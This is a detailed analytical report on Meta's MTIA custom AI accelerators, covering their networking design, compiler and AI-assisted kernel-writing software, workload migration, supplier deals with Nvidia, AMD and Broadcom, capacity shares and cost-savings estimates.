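This requires a lot of communication between chips. For each batch of examples, the chips first exchange the table rows they need. Each chip then makes its predictions and works out how the model should change. Finally, the chips combine their changes to the neural network so they all have the same version for the next batch. The arithmetic between these exchanges is fairly light, so chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting.

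In a typical GPU server, the network card is separate from the GPU, and the programs that manage communication run on the same cores as training. Meta put the network hardware inside the MTIA 300 package. Two chiplets each contain six network interfaces, and 16 small processors called message engines handle communication and add up numbers arriving from other chips, so the main compute grid can continue training.

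Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, describe the first configuration. Eight of the 12 interfaces connect the 16 chips in a rack, and two connect the rack to others. Together these ten can carry 1 TB a second, and the two spare interfaces would raise the total to 1.2 TB. In tests within a rack, the chips reached 0.94 TB a second. Communicating at the same time slowed heavy arithmetic on the main grid by about 0.5%. On GPUs the loss can be over 20%, according to Meta (2026).

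Meta also tested a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 chips. It says communication was 3.9 times faster than on an equivalent GPU cluster, but this result doesn't cover the rest of training. If communication takes half of the training time on GPUs without overlapping with arithmetic, and the arithmetic takes equally long on both systems, training would be about 1.6 times faster overall.

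The benefit also depends on message size. Bland and colleagues report that MTIA 300 was notably faster than Nvidia's H100 with 16 or more chips or with messages over 16 megabytes, but that the H100 tended to be faster with small messages. This trade-off suits Meta when training ranking models, which involves mostly medium and large messages, but inference for language models often involves small ones. Meta's engineers have since enabled the main grid to send messages directly, which cut the time for a small exchange to under six microseconds, and they see this as groundwork for the later chips.

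Meta claims less for MTIA 300 overall than it does for MTIA 200. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it said the chip matches GPUs in performance at a competitive total cost of ownership, according to ServeTheHome (2026). That is still enough to make MTIA 300 a usable alternative for this kind of training. But the H100 dates from 2022, and a comparison with Nvidia's current systems might give a different result.

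### The software barrier

A chip can take over a GPU's work only if every operation in the model has a kernel, a small program that performs it. Meta builds its models with PyTorch, a framework it created. PyTorch has almost 200 operations in its core library and more than 540 in the full one, according to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

Kernels written for GPUs must be translated before they can run on MTIA. On a GPU, the hardware controls much of the timing and keeps recently used data close by. An MTIA programmer has to move data in and out of each processing element's memory explicitly, and order the commands so that the circuits stay busy. Few engineers know how to do this well, and they must redo some of it for each new generation of the chip.

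Zhu and colleagues addressed the problem by building a compiler that translates Triton, a language programmers already use to write GPU kernels, into code for MTIA 200. The compiler first checks whether the kernel reads memory in a regular pattern. If it does, a dedicated circuit can move the data in large blocks; otherwise the cores have to fetch it in small pieces, which is much slower. The compiler then assigns each calculation to the fastest circuit that can do it and plans how to use each processing element's memory.

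By the time of the paper, Meta was using Triton kernels in about 60 types of production model, a number that had tripled in a single quarter. The kernels accounted for 50% of those models' layers and 47% of their running time outside matrix multiplication. Zhu and colleagues found the Triton kernels competitive in speed with C++ kernels that experts had tuned by hand.

These are good results for a chip so unlike a GPU, but the 47% is not a share of total running time, because it leaves out matrix multiplication, often the heaviest part of a model. The compiler also needed some MTIA-specific additions to the language for the most demanding kernels. Meta says that models can run on its chips without MTIA-specific rewrites. That may well be true, but the eight months of work on the advertising model suggest that getting a model to run on MTIA is much easier than making it cheaper to run there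 than on a GPU.

Missing kernels are a more basic obstacle. Liao, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelEvolve*, explain that Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data before it reaches the neural network. These operations involve little arithmetic, but if even one has no MTIA kernel, Meta has to postpone the model or prepare its data on separate servers. In one production example, using separate servers raised the 99th-percentile delay from 61 to 97 milliseconds, and Meta needs it to stay under 100.

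An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. KernelEvolve, an AI system, does this in hours. It writes several versions, tests them for correctness and speed, and uses the results to write better ones. Language models were not trained on the documentation for Meta's private hardware, so the system adds the relevant parts to their instructions.

KernelEvolve solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing. It also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three types of hardware. Those operations are less than a third of the full PyTorch library, though many of the others are rarely needed. The best result across Nvidia, AMD and Meta hardware was a kernel that ran 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, but that comparison was not with an expert-tuned kernel.

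The software barrier is therefore falling quickly for ranking models. AI-written kernels may help even more with new chips, because Meta plans a new generation every six months and has too few experts to rewrite all its kernels that often. But Nvidia's customers can use the same tools, and KernelEvolve also improves Meta's GPU kernels, so not all of its speed gains favor MTIA.

### What has moved and what has not

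| Workload | Position in December 2026 | Chips involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation inference | Moved at large scale, with GPUs still in use | MTIA 200 |
| Ranking and recommendation training | Partly moved | MTIA 300 |
| Generative AI inference | Planned mainly for 2027, perhaps with a start in late 2026 | MTIA 400, 450 and 500 |
| Training of the largest language models | Almost certainly still on GPUs | None yet |

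Meta's chips can most clearly replace Nvidia's in ranking inference. Meta (2026) said in March that it used hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to run models for ads and ordinary posts. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said ranking and recommendation was the area where Meta used the most custom chips, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

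Meta still uses GPUs for this work, though. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Andromeda, which picks the first few thousand candidate ads, runs on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. Meta has not published how it divides the work among them, so the share of ad decisions that MTIA handles is unknown. The mix is partly deliberate. Meta can run the same model on GPUs or MTIA chips and move traffic between them, which is useful if one is scarce.

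Meta is at an earlier stage in using its chips to train ranking models. MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, but the 40-chip test is small compared with the work that remains on GPUs. Meta's large advertising model, GEM, passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that serve users. In November 2025, Meta said it trained GEM on thousands of GPUs, as Rijo notes. Meta may have since moved some of that training to its own chips, but GEM is more like a large language model than older ranking models are, and MTIA 300 is less suited to the heavy arithmetic it requires.

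Judging by their specifications, Meta's later chips look suitable for generative AI inference. They have the memory bandwidth that MTIA 200 lacked, and 72 MTIA 400 chips can be connected closely enough to share a large model. But there are no results yet for these chips comparable to the ISCA results. Lab tests, which MTIA 400 had passed by March, cannot show how often chips will fail in a data center or how much money they will save there. Meta discovered the problems with MTIA 200 only after installing it in thousands of servers. It could encounter similar problems in 2027, when it wants to install new chips much faster.

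Meta almost certainly still trains its largest language models on GPUs, as it did with Llama. In its March announcement, Meta describes the new chips as groundwork for future generative AI training but gives no date for starting it. According to a March news report carried by LexisNexis, Meta has had some success with inference chips but has struggled to make one that can train generative models. The reported cancellation of Olympus fits that account.

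Meta says MTIA 400, 450 and 500 can handle every workload, so in principle it could train language models on them, but their design favors inference. MTIA 500 is 2.5 times as fast as MTIA 400 with 4-bit numbers, but only two-thirds faster with 16-bit numbers. Inference can often use very short numbers without much loss of quality, while training usually needs more precision because it depends on many tiny changes adding up correctly. Meta has also not demonstrated MTIA in a training run close to the scale a large language model needs.

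Li said in March that Meta still wanted to develop processors for training AI models, according to Griffin and Ludlow. Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice president in charge of the program, told them his team usually takes two years to bring a design to production. If Meta started a new training chip soon after cancelling Olympus, the chip would reach production around early 2028. It could be ready sooner if Meta reused existing chiplets. Another failed design would delay it toward the end of the Broadcom partnership in 2029.

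## How much of Meta's computing would still depend on Nvidia?

Nvidia will probably still provide more than half of Meta's AI computing at the end of 2028, even if Broadcom delivers all three gigawatts of MTIA chips it expects to by then. Meta's total capacity is growing so fast that a very large order for its own chips makes up only a small part of that total. Nvidia's share can therefore fall while Meta buys more from Nvidia each year.

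### Meta's other commitments

The Broadcom agreement followed commitments that Meta had made to Nvidia, AMD, Arm, CoreWeave and Nebius by mid-April 2026, according to The Next Web. CoreWeave and Nebius are "neoclouds", companies that fill data centers with AI chips and rent them out. In February, The Information reported that Meta had also agreed to rent Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Duration | Intended work | Kind |
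|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17 February 2026 | Millions of GPUs, plus processors and networking | Several years, no published end date | Training and inference | Purchase |
| AMD | 24 February 2026 | Up to 6 GW of GPUs | Several years, with first deliveries planned for late 2026 | AI work in general | Purchase, with 6 GW as a ceiling |
| Arm | March 2026 | Not published | Several chip generations | Ordinary software that runs alongside accelerators | Joint development |
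| Broadcom | 14 April 2026 | More than 1 GW of MTIA chips | Plans through 2029 | Mainly inference | Purchase, with later gigawatts only planned |
| Google (TPUs in its cloud) | Reported in February 2026 | Reportedly billions of dollars | Reportedly several years | AI models | Rental |
| Google (TPUs for Meta's buildings) | Reported in November 2025 | Not published | From 2027 at the earliest | Not published | Talks only |
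| CoreWeave | September 2025 and April 2026 | Up to $14.2 billion, then about $21 billion | Through 2031 and 2032 | AI work on Nvidia systems | Rental |
| Nebius | November 2025 and March 2026 | About $3 billion, then $12 billion | About five years each | AI work, the larger deal on Nvidia systems | Rental |
| Nebius (extra capacity) | March 2026 | Up to $15 billion | About five years | Not published | Rental of whatever Nebius cannot sell to others |

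These deals are hard to compare because the companies measured them in chips, gigawatts or dollars. A rough conversion suggests that the Nvidia order is at least as big as everything Broadcom expects to deliver by the end of 2028. The Nvidia order is for "millions" of GPUs, which means at least two million. Meta runs Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 GPU at 750 watts, so two million of them would draw 1.5 gigawatts, or about 3 gigawatts including the rest of the data center. Nvidia's newer chips draw more.

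The Arm deal does little to reduce Meta's need for GPUs. Arm's chips are central processors, which run ordinary software and feed data to the accelerators. They can replace Nvidia's central processors, but not its GPUs.

AMD's chips are a much closer substitute for Nvidia's. AMD gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many GPUs Meta buys, so Meta has a financial reason to buy more than the first gigawatt.

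Some of AMD's chips may take work from MTIA as well as from Nvidia. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) describes a reported version of AMD's new GPU with a third of the usual memory. It would be cheaper, less versatile, and optimized for recommendation systems, the work that MTIA already does best.

### Capital spending and the 14-gigawatt target

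In January 2026, Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion on capital projects during the year. On 21 October, it raised the bottom of its forecast to that amount, from $130 billion in July, and kept the top at $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with $19.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion.

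Meta can still afford to expand. Meta (2026) reported quarterly operating income of $13 billion, even after a legal settlement of about $10 billion. But it no longer funds all its investment with cash from its business, and it has begun to share data center costs with outside investors. In July it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas.

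According to an internal memo that Paul and colleagues reported on in July, Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and to double that number in 2027. The journalists describe the result as overall computing power of 14 gigawatts, which suggests that 14 is the total. But "deploy" could also mean that Meta would add seven gigawatts in 2026 and another 14 in 2027, for a total of at least 21.

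The cost of a gigawatt helps decide between these readings. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts expect Meta to deploy five to six gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027 for about $200 billion, or $33–40 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, adding 14 gigawatts in one year would cost roughly $470–560 billion. Gerut cites a forecast that the whole technology industry will spend $1.2 trillion on infrastructure in 2027, so Meta alone would account for about 40% or more of it.

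If 14 gigawatts is a total, Meta needs to add only seven in 2027. Bank of America's five to six gigawatts would cover most of that, and rented capacity could supply the rest. The calculations below therefore treat seven and 14 gigawatts as Meta's totals at the end of 2026 and 2027.

### MTIA's share in 2027 and 2028

Meta's first order from Broadcom, for one gigawatt, is about 7% of 14 gigawatts. Meta is unlikely to have all of it running by the end of 2027, because deliveries start only in the second half of that year. If half of the order is running by then, its share would be 3.6%.

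On Broadcom's September earnings call, Tan said the company could ship significantly more chips than it had forecast, but wondered whether customers would deploy them "on a timely basis" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He was speaking about customers in general, and Meta may do better than most.

Bank of America appears to expect a faster start. Its analysts assume that chips make up 60% of the $200 billion, or $120 billion, and that custom chips cost 40% less than the alternatives. Meta would save $48 billion if it used only its own chips. The bank estimates savings of $8.5 billion, which implies that MTIA replaces about $21 billion of other companies' chips, or 18% of the total. Eighteen percent of five or six gigawatts is about one gigawatt. The bank therefore seems to assume that Meta will deploy the whole first order, or a similar amount of MTIA hardware from earlier orders,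 in 2027.

MTIA's share in 2028 depends on how fast the rest of Meta's capacity grows. In the table, Meta either adds seven gigawatts in 2028, as it would in 2027, and reaches 21, or doubles its capacity again and reaches 28. Both cases assume that all three gigawatts of MTIA chips are running by the end of 2028. AMD has not published a full delivery schedule, so the table shows each case with half and with all of AMD's six gigawatts delivered.

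| Meta's total at the end of 2028 | MTIA | AMD | Nvidia and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 GW | 3 GW (14%) | 3 GW (14%) | 15 GW (71%) |
| 21 GW | 3 GW (14%) | 6 GW (29%) | 12 GW (57%) |
| 28 GW | 3 GW (11%) | 3 GW (11%) | 22 GW (79%) |
| 28 GW | 3 GW (11%) | 6 GW (21%) | 19 GW (68%) |

The last column is an upper limit for Nvidia, since it also includes TPUs, ordinary servers, and the AMD and MTIA chips that Meta installed under earlier orders, but Nvidia probably accounts for most of it. Even in the case least favorable to Nvidia, the column comes to 12 gigawatts, far more than the 7 gigawatts Meta planned to have in total at the end of 2026.

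MTIA has a larger share of Meta's new capacity than of its total. If Meta grows from seven gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 at the end of 2028, three gigawatts of MTIA chips would be 21% of the 14 gigawatts added. If Meta reaches 28 gigawatts instead, they would be 14% of the additions. The share of new capacity is a better guide to the sales Nvidia might lose, because Nvidia earns money mainly when Meta installs new chips.

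MTIA's share would be highest if Meta's computing capacity stopped growing. If the total stayed at its end-of-2028 level of 14 gigawatts, three gigawatts of MTIA chips would be 21% of it. This is an extreme case, because Meta would have to replace or retire other hardware to make room for them.

### Why a share of power is not a share of computing

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, a paper that Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) at Meta and AMD published in October, shows that two GPUs can do nearly the same amount of work at different power levels. They trained a set of Meta's recommendation models on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200. After they tuned the software, the AMD chip processed on average 1% more data than the Nvidia chip, but Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts and the B200 at 750.

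For the same chip power, the Nvidia GPUs therefore did about 32% more training. If Meta split its power equally between the two chips and used them only for this work, the Nvidia GPUs would do 57% of the computing. The result depends on Meta's setup, because Meta limits the B200's power so that it can cool the chip with air, while other companies commonly run it at 1,000 watts. AMD's newer chips may also be more efficient than the MI350X.

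How Meta's MTIA chips compare with Nvidia's depends on the task. Per watt, the MTIA 500 will have about 50% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B200, which has eight terabytes per second at 750 watts, but roughly the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If memory bandwidth is the limit, a gigawatt of MTIA 500s could therefore generate much more text with a language model than a gigawatt of B200s, but it would have no clear advantage in heavy training. Nvidia's newer chips may narrow the gap.

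Power can be a misleading measure of how much computing Meta's existing MTIA chips do. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of them and would need many GPUs to replace them. Yet even half a million MTIA 200s would draw only about 43 megawatts. Including the rest of the data center, the total would be about 85 megawatts, or 1.2% of seven gigawatts.

Conversely, a one-gigawatt cluster of new accelerators counts fully toward Meta's total even if its software is immature and the chips are idle much of the time. Both problems are quite likely in the first months of a new MTIA generation.

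### Nvidia chips in rented capacity

Counting only the chips Meta buys would understate its reliance on Nvidia, because Meta also rents computing that runs on Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, one of the companies it rents from, fills its data centers with Nvidia GPUs. Nebius has said it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for its larger Meta contract.

For example, if Meta owned 12 gigawatts of capacity and eight ran on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's share would be 67%. If Meta also rented two gigawatts that ran entirely on Nvidia chips, the share would rise to 71%. Counting only the capacity Meta owns would therefore understate its reliance on Nvidia.

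The rented capacity is probably about this size. The CoreWeave and Nebius contracts add up to about $50 billion, or $65 billion with the extra Nebius capacity. At the $33–40 billion per gigawatt implied by Bank of America's figures, that would pay for roughly 1.3 to two gigawatts. The actual capacity may well be lower, because the rent also covers electricity and the owners' profit.

Meta has planned to rent computing since at least October 2025, when it said in its results that it would meet its growing needs both by building and by contracting with cloud providers (Meta, 2025). On the July 2026 earnings call, Li listed third-party cloud services last among three reasons for higher infrastructure costs. In October, she listed them first, according to the translated transcript in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). Companies often put the largest item first, so rentals may have become the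 main source of growth in those costs, though Meta did not publish the amounts.

If Meta rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company at a fixed price, an increase in Nvidia's prices does not affect Meta until the contract ends. After that, the cloud company will try to pass on what it pays for new chips. A shortage at Nvidia could delay rented capacity as well as Meta's own, because the cloud company also has to get its chips from Nvidia.

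Not all rented capacity runs on Nvidia chips. Renting TPUs from Google reduces Meta's use of Nvidia, and Meta can start using them without waiting for a new chip of its own. Meta may also rent out some of its own capacity. On the July call, Zuckerberg said the company was getting many offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid. If Meta rents out its Nvidia GPUs, its purchases will overstate how much of its own work depends on Nvidia.

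### Diversifying or buying everything available

Meta's orders could mean that it is moving away from Nvidia, or that it needs far more computing than Nvidia can supply and is buying from anyone who has chips to sell. There is good evidence for both.

Zhang and colleagues write that Meta uses Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips together to reduce costs and avoid being locked in to one vendor. Meta's software had been tuned for Nvidia chips for years, and models moved directly to AMD's GPUs ran slowly at first. Meta's engineers raised training speed by up to 50% by changing the models, choosing better kernels and using AI agents to adapt code.

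Models that can run on AMD GPUs now account for over 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by the resources they use. This may be a better measure of dependence on Nvidia than any share of power. If Nvidia raised its prices, Meta could in principle move those models to AMD chips, but the difficulty is having enough of them. Meta trains on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs, and even 90,000 of them would need only about 0.2 gigawatts. Its language model training on AMD has so far used clusters of just over 2,000 GPUs.

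The main evidence for a shortage is what Meta's executives said in July. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the analyst Douglas Anmuth asked why Meta was considering selling computing while also buying it from others. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". Li said Meta was short of supply and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. Even its established advertising and social media business could have profitably used more computing than it could get.

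Meta still appeared to be short of computing when it reported its October results. About six weeks earlier, it had launched Muse, a personal AI agent that carries out tasks such as shopping. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, but it used so much computing that Meta had not yet released it worldwide. Zuckerberg expected Muse to become more than ten times as efficient within a year, according to Eastmoney. He also said Meta was building enough capacity to serve over a billion users in the next few years. A billion users is a hundred times as many as 10 million, so even if Muse became ten times as efficient, it would need about ten times as much computing as it uses now.

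A company in this position has little reason to cut its orders from Nvidia. The memo that Paul and colleagues reported on is consistent with this, since Meta meant its Iris chip to supplement the GPUs it buys from Nvidia and AMD. According to the memo, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". That gave Meta a reason to want alternatives, but it kept buying GPUs.

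For 2026 and 2027, the shortage explains Meta's behavior better than a desire to leave Nvidia does. Meta signed the Nvidia and AMD deals a week apart, rented more Nvidia capacity in the following two months, and raised the lower end of its spending forecast again in October. If leaving were its main goal, it would have put more of that money elsewhere. Its work on AMD and MTIA chips does diversify its supply, but the main effect so far is to let Meta use more kinds of chips at once.

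The two explanations will be easier to tell apart when supply improves, because only then can Meta turn down chips it does not prefer. That could happen in 2028. Li said in July that Meta was securing land and power for that year but would choose chips later, and that its custom chips would give it "supply chain leverage". If Meta can choose freely in 2028, the two gigawatts of MTIA chips it had not yet ordered in June will have to compete with Nvidia's and AMD's newest chips, and Meta could use the same leverage against Broadcom.

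## How much could Meta save?

At published prices, Meta could save roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of its own chips if they do as much useful work as the GPUs they replace. If they do about a fifth less, Meta saves nothing. Meta has not published how much work the chips it will install in 2027 do compared with GPUs, so every savings forecast depends on a guess about their performance.

### What a custom chip costs

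Meta's largest known fixed cost for its chips is its purchase of Rivos for more than $2.5 billion, according to *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, a SemiAnalysis article by Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026). Rivos gave Meta people who could manage manufacturing and testing without Broadcom. Ma and colleagues think Meta could have built such a team itself for perhaps $100 million a year or more. Meta must also absorb the cost of failed designs such as Olympus, which will never produce any chips to spread that cost over. Phoebe, a new project that uses Rivos technology, will not be ready for its first manufacturing run until 2028.

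The price of each chip covers the processor, its HBM, its packaging and Broadcom's profit. Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter that ended in August 2026, according to StatementDog. Finance chief Amie Thuener first said 76% but corrected herself later in the call. Her predecessor, Kirsten Spears, said in June that custom chips have lower margins than Broadcom's networking products.

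Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At Nvidia's margin of about 75%, it sells for $40,000. At a 67% margin, it sells for about $30,000, which saves the buyer about a quarter of the price. To sell the chip at half of Nvidia's price, Broadcom would have to accept a 50% margin. Any other saving has to come from a chip that is cheaper to make. MTIA 200 was cheaper partly because it had no HBM, but the newer MTIA chips have a lot of it.

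Networking is another large expense. It made up almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the spring quarter and 27% in the summer quarter. Meta must also buy boards, racks and cooling from other companies, because Broadcom sells "only chips", according to Spears in MarketBeat's transcript of the June call.

Software labor and electricity cost less. If Meta employed 500 engineers on MTIA software at $500,000 each, it would spend $250 million a year. Electricity for a one-gigawatt load running all year would cost about $500 million at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

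### The savings formula

A fair comparison has to hold the amount of work constant. If Meta installs N gigawatts of custom chips, and each gigawatt does r times as much useful work as a gigawatt of GPUs, it would need r × N gigawatts of GPUs to do the same job. The saving is:

Saving = N × [r × (G + B) − (C + B)] − F

- G is the cost of GPU hardware per gigawatt.
- C is the cost of custom hardware per gigawatt.
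- B is the cost of buildings, power equipment and everything else that a gigawatt needs with either kind of chip.
- F is the fixed cost of design and software.

Useful work means posts ranked or tokens generated over the hardware's life, so r falls if the chips sit idle or the software is slow.

Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*, estimated that a gigawatt costs roughly $35 billion "for the chips alone". According to *Meta Platforms Extends MTIA Chip Partnership Through 2029 Multi-Gigawatt Buildouts*, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated after the April deal that each gigawatt would bring Broadcom about $25 billion in hardware revenue. On these estimates, Meta would save $10 billion per gigawatt before fixed costs if its custom chips did the same work per gigawatt as the $35 billion chips. On hardware spending alone, it would break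 even if they did 25/35, or about 71%, as much.

Buildings and power raise that threshold, because a company with slower chips needs more of both. Bank of America's September figures for Meta imply $13–16 billion per gigawatt for everything except chips. With B at $15 billion, the break-even point is 40/50, or 80%. The table also shows the effect of $3 billion in fixed costs spread over three gigawatts.

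| Work per GW compared with GPUs | Saving per GW, hardware only | With buildings and power | With fixed costs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$4 billion | −$10 billion | −$11 billion |
| 71% | $0 | −$4 billion | −$5 billion |
| 80% | $3 billion | $0 | −$1 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 120% | $17 billion | $20 billion | $19 billion |

If Meta stopped after one gigawatt, the whole $3 billion would count against that gigawatt, and the break-even point would rise from 82% to 86%. Five years of electricity would add only about one percentage point.

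MTIA 200 did 0.8 to 1.21 times as much work per watt as older GPUs on nine ranking models, which at these prices ranges from break-even to a large saving. The only comparison for the newer chips comes from Song, the vice president who runs the program. He said in September that they run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping, according to 杨, in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He gave no ratio. Meta received its first 12 samples of Arke on 1 September, and their measured performance was within 2–3% of its simulations. That makes a serious design flaw less likely, though the chip still needed months of debugging and tuning.

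The formula also helps explain why Meta dropped Olympus, which was meant to handle both training and inference. Song said a chip costing about 30% more for that versatility would be completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. If C rises by 30%, from $25 billion to $32.5 billion, the break-even point rises from 80% to 95%.

### Do the two prices cover the same things?

The $35 billion appears to exclude networking. The $25 billion may include it, since Meta's first order covers both accelerators and networking, but the article reporting Mizuho's estimate describes the figure only as "hardware revenue". The article also says the deal will help Meta expand its "TPU v8", a Google chip. Either the writer confused Google's chips with Meta's or the estimate was partly about TPUs, so the estimate deserves some caution.

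The hardware break-even point depends heavily on which estimates include networking. Suppose networking costs $8 billion per gigawatt with either kind of chip. If Mizuho's figure includes it and the GPU figure does not, GPUs cost $43 billion with networking added, and the break-even point falls to 58%. If only the GPU figure includes it, custom hardware costs $33 billion against $35 billion for GPUs, and the break-even point rises to 94%.

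Newer estimates are mostly lower. On Broadcom's September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon divided the company's AI revenue forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 by the roughly 30 gigawatts its customers had planned. He got $11–12 billion per gigawatt, while a competitor, presumably Nvidia, had suggested around $40 billion. Tan said this proved his point that custom chips cost less than half as much.

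The comparison doesn't quite prove this. Tan had just told Rasgon that Broadcom expected somewhat fewer than 30 gigawatts to go into production in those two years. If the forecasts cover only 20 gigawatts, the figure is about $17 billion. And if the $40 billion includes racks and other equipment that Broadcom does not sell, that equipment accounts for part of the gap.

In July, Bank of America's analysts cut their estimate of Meta's cost per gigawatt from about $45 billion to about $22 billion, according to AllMind's *The real reason Meta shares are surging*. They appear to have divided Meta's 2026 capital spending of up to $145 billion by the 6.5 gigawatts it expected to deploy that year. This probably understates the cost of new capacity, because Meta may have paid for some of those gigawatts earlier or rented them. The bank's September figures imply $33–40 billion per gigawatt.

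| Estimate | Cost per GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bass and Ghaffary, October 2025 | $35 billion | AI chips alone |
| Bank of America on AMD, early 2026 | $17.5–20 billion | AMD's revenue |
| Mizuho, after the April 2026 deal | $25 billion | Broadcom's hardware revenue |
| Rasgon, September 2026 | $11–12 billion | Broadcom's AI revenue |
| Bank of America on Meta, September 2026 | $20–24 billion | Chips from outside suppliers |

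Meta can also buy GPUs from AMD, so Nvidia's prices are not the only benchmark for MTIA. If AMD's GPUs cost $20 billion per gigawatt, the estimate in AllMind's *Meta-AMD AI deal boosts scale but extends high capex cycle, analysts say*, and Broadcom's hardware costs $25 billion, MTIA would be more expensive than AMD's GPUs even if both did the same work per gigawatt. To save Meta money against AMD, MTIA would need a price closer to Rasgon's estimate or more output per gigawatt than AMD's chips.

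### Where the $8.5 billion estimate comes from

Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips, according to a report by Duprey on 17 September 2026. Meta has not issued a savings forecast. The bank also recommended buying Meta's shares at the time, according to *Meta baut eigene KI-Chips* (2026), a German news report.

A 40% discount on all the chips in the bank's $200 billion budget for Meta would save $48 billion, not the headline figure that Duprey says results from multiplying the bank's assumptions. The headline figure works only if MTIA accounts for about 18% of the chip spending, or roughly one gigawatt.

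The bank's assumptions are otherwise fairly moderate. Under them, outside suppliers' chips cost $20–24 billion per gigawatt, and Meta's own cost $12–14 billion if the 40% discount applies to equal amounts of power. That would save $8–10 billion per gigawatt, close to the $10 billion calculated from the older, higher prices. The discount is also slightly smaller than the average saving Meta measured on MTIA 200. However, MTIA 200 is a much simpler chip, and Meta claimed only that MTIA 300's cost was competitive.

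The savings estimate is weaker on timing. Broadcom starts delivering the one-gigawatt order in the second half of 2027, and if half of it arrives by December, the saving is only $4–5 billion. In September, Song said Meta had committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months, which supports a faster start. That total probably includes earlier orders, and some of the chips may arrive in 2026. Meta could still buy a full gigawatt of chips in 2027, but there is little room for delay.

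If the bank is right, the saving would add about $1.7 billion a year to Meta's profit over five years, rather than $8.5 billion in 2027, because companies spread the cost of servers over their useful life. Total spending might not fall, since Meta is short of computing capacity and is likely to use the money for more chips. The benefit would then be extra capacity worth about 4% of the $200 billion budget.

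### Can Meta get a lower price from Nvidia?

MTIA could also save Meta money on the Nvidia chips it still buys. If Nvidia believes Meta can move work elsewhere, it has a reason to lower the price of the whole order. Five gigawatts of Nvidia hardware at $35 billion per gigawatt would cost $175 billion. A 5% discount would save $8.75 billion, slightly more than Bank of America's estimate of the savings from MTIA itself.

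Threatening to switch suppliers gives Meta leverage only if Nvidia would struggle to sell the chips to someone else. In November 2025, when Google was offering TPU capacity to Meta, Mizuho's analysts said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out through 2026, according to *TPU headlines is positive for Broadcom but Nvidia ’still the king’* (2025). If so, Nvidia could sell Meta's share to other customers. Meta might still use its alternatives to get earlier delivery or better contract terms.

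Nvidia's results show no sign of a general price cut. Its gross margin rose to 75% in the quarter it reported in February 2026, when it aimed to stay in the mid-70s, according to Fortune (2026). The margin was still 75% in the quarter it reported in August, and revenue had more than doubled in a year. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast a margin of 71–72% for the following quarter, but that is weak evidence that customers negotiated lower prices, because Nvidia's costs were also rising.

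These results rule out large discounts for all customers, but a private discount for Meta could easily go unnoticed in them. If Meta accounted for 10% of Nvidia's sales and got 10% off, Nvidia's margin would fall from 75% to about 74.7%.

The evidence of concessions from AMD is better. Its shares traded at about $211 around the time of the February agreement, so the 160 million shares it offered Meta were worth about $34 billion. Spread over six gigawatts, that is $5.6 billion per gigawatt, or roughly 30% of the revenue Bank of America expected AMD to earn. Meta gets all the shares only if it meets every condition, and their value changes with AMD's share price. AMD also had its own reason to be generous because it wanted to win business from Nvidia. MTIA may have helped Meta negotiate, but nobody has shown that it did.

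### Nvidia's argument about cost per token

Nvidia argues that customers should compare chips by the cost of their output instead of their price. In Nvidia's February 2026 results, Huang said the company's Grace Blackwell systems delivered "an order-of-magnitude lower cost per token" and that Vera Rubin would extend the lead. He did not say what he was comparing them with.

The savings formula confirms this reasoning. If GPUs did twice as much work per gigawatt as custom chips, r would be 0.5, and Meta would have to spend $80 billion on custom chips and buildings to match $50 billion of GPUs and buildings. If custom chips did less than 30% as much work per gigawatt as GPUs, using them would cost more even if the chips were free, because of the buildings and power they would need.

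The argument is even stronger when power is scarce. Tan said in September that AI labs could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If Meta earned that much and could not get more power, chips that did 80% as much work would cost it $6 billion a year in lost revenue. In less than two years, those losses would exceed the $10 billion saved on hardware.

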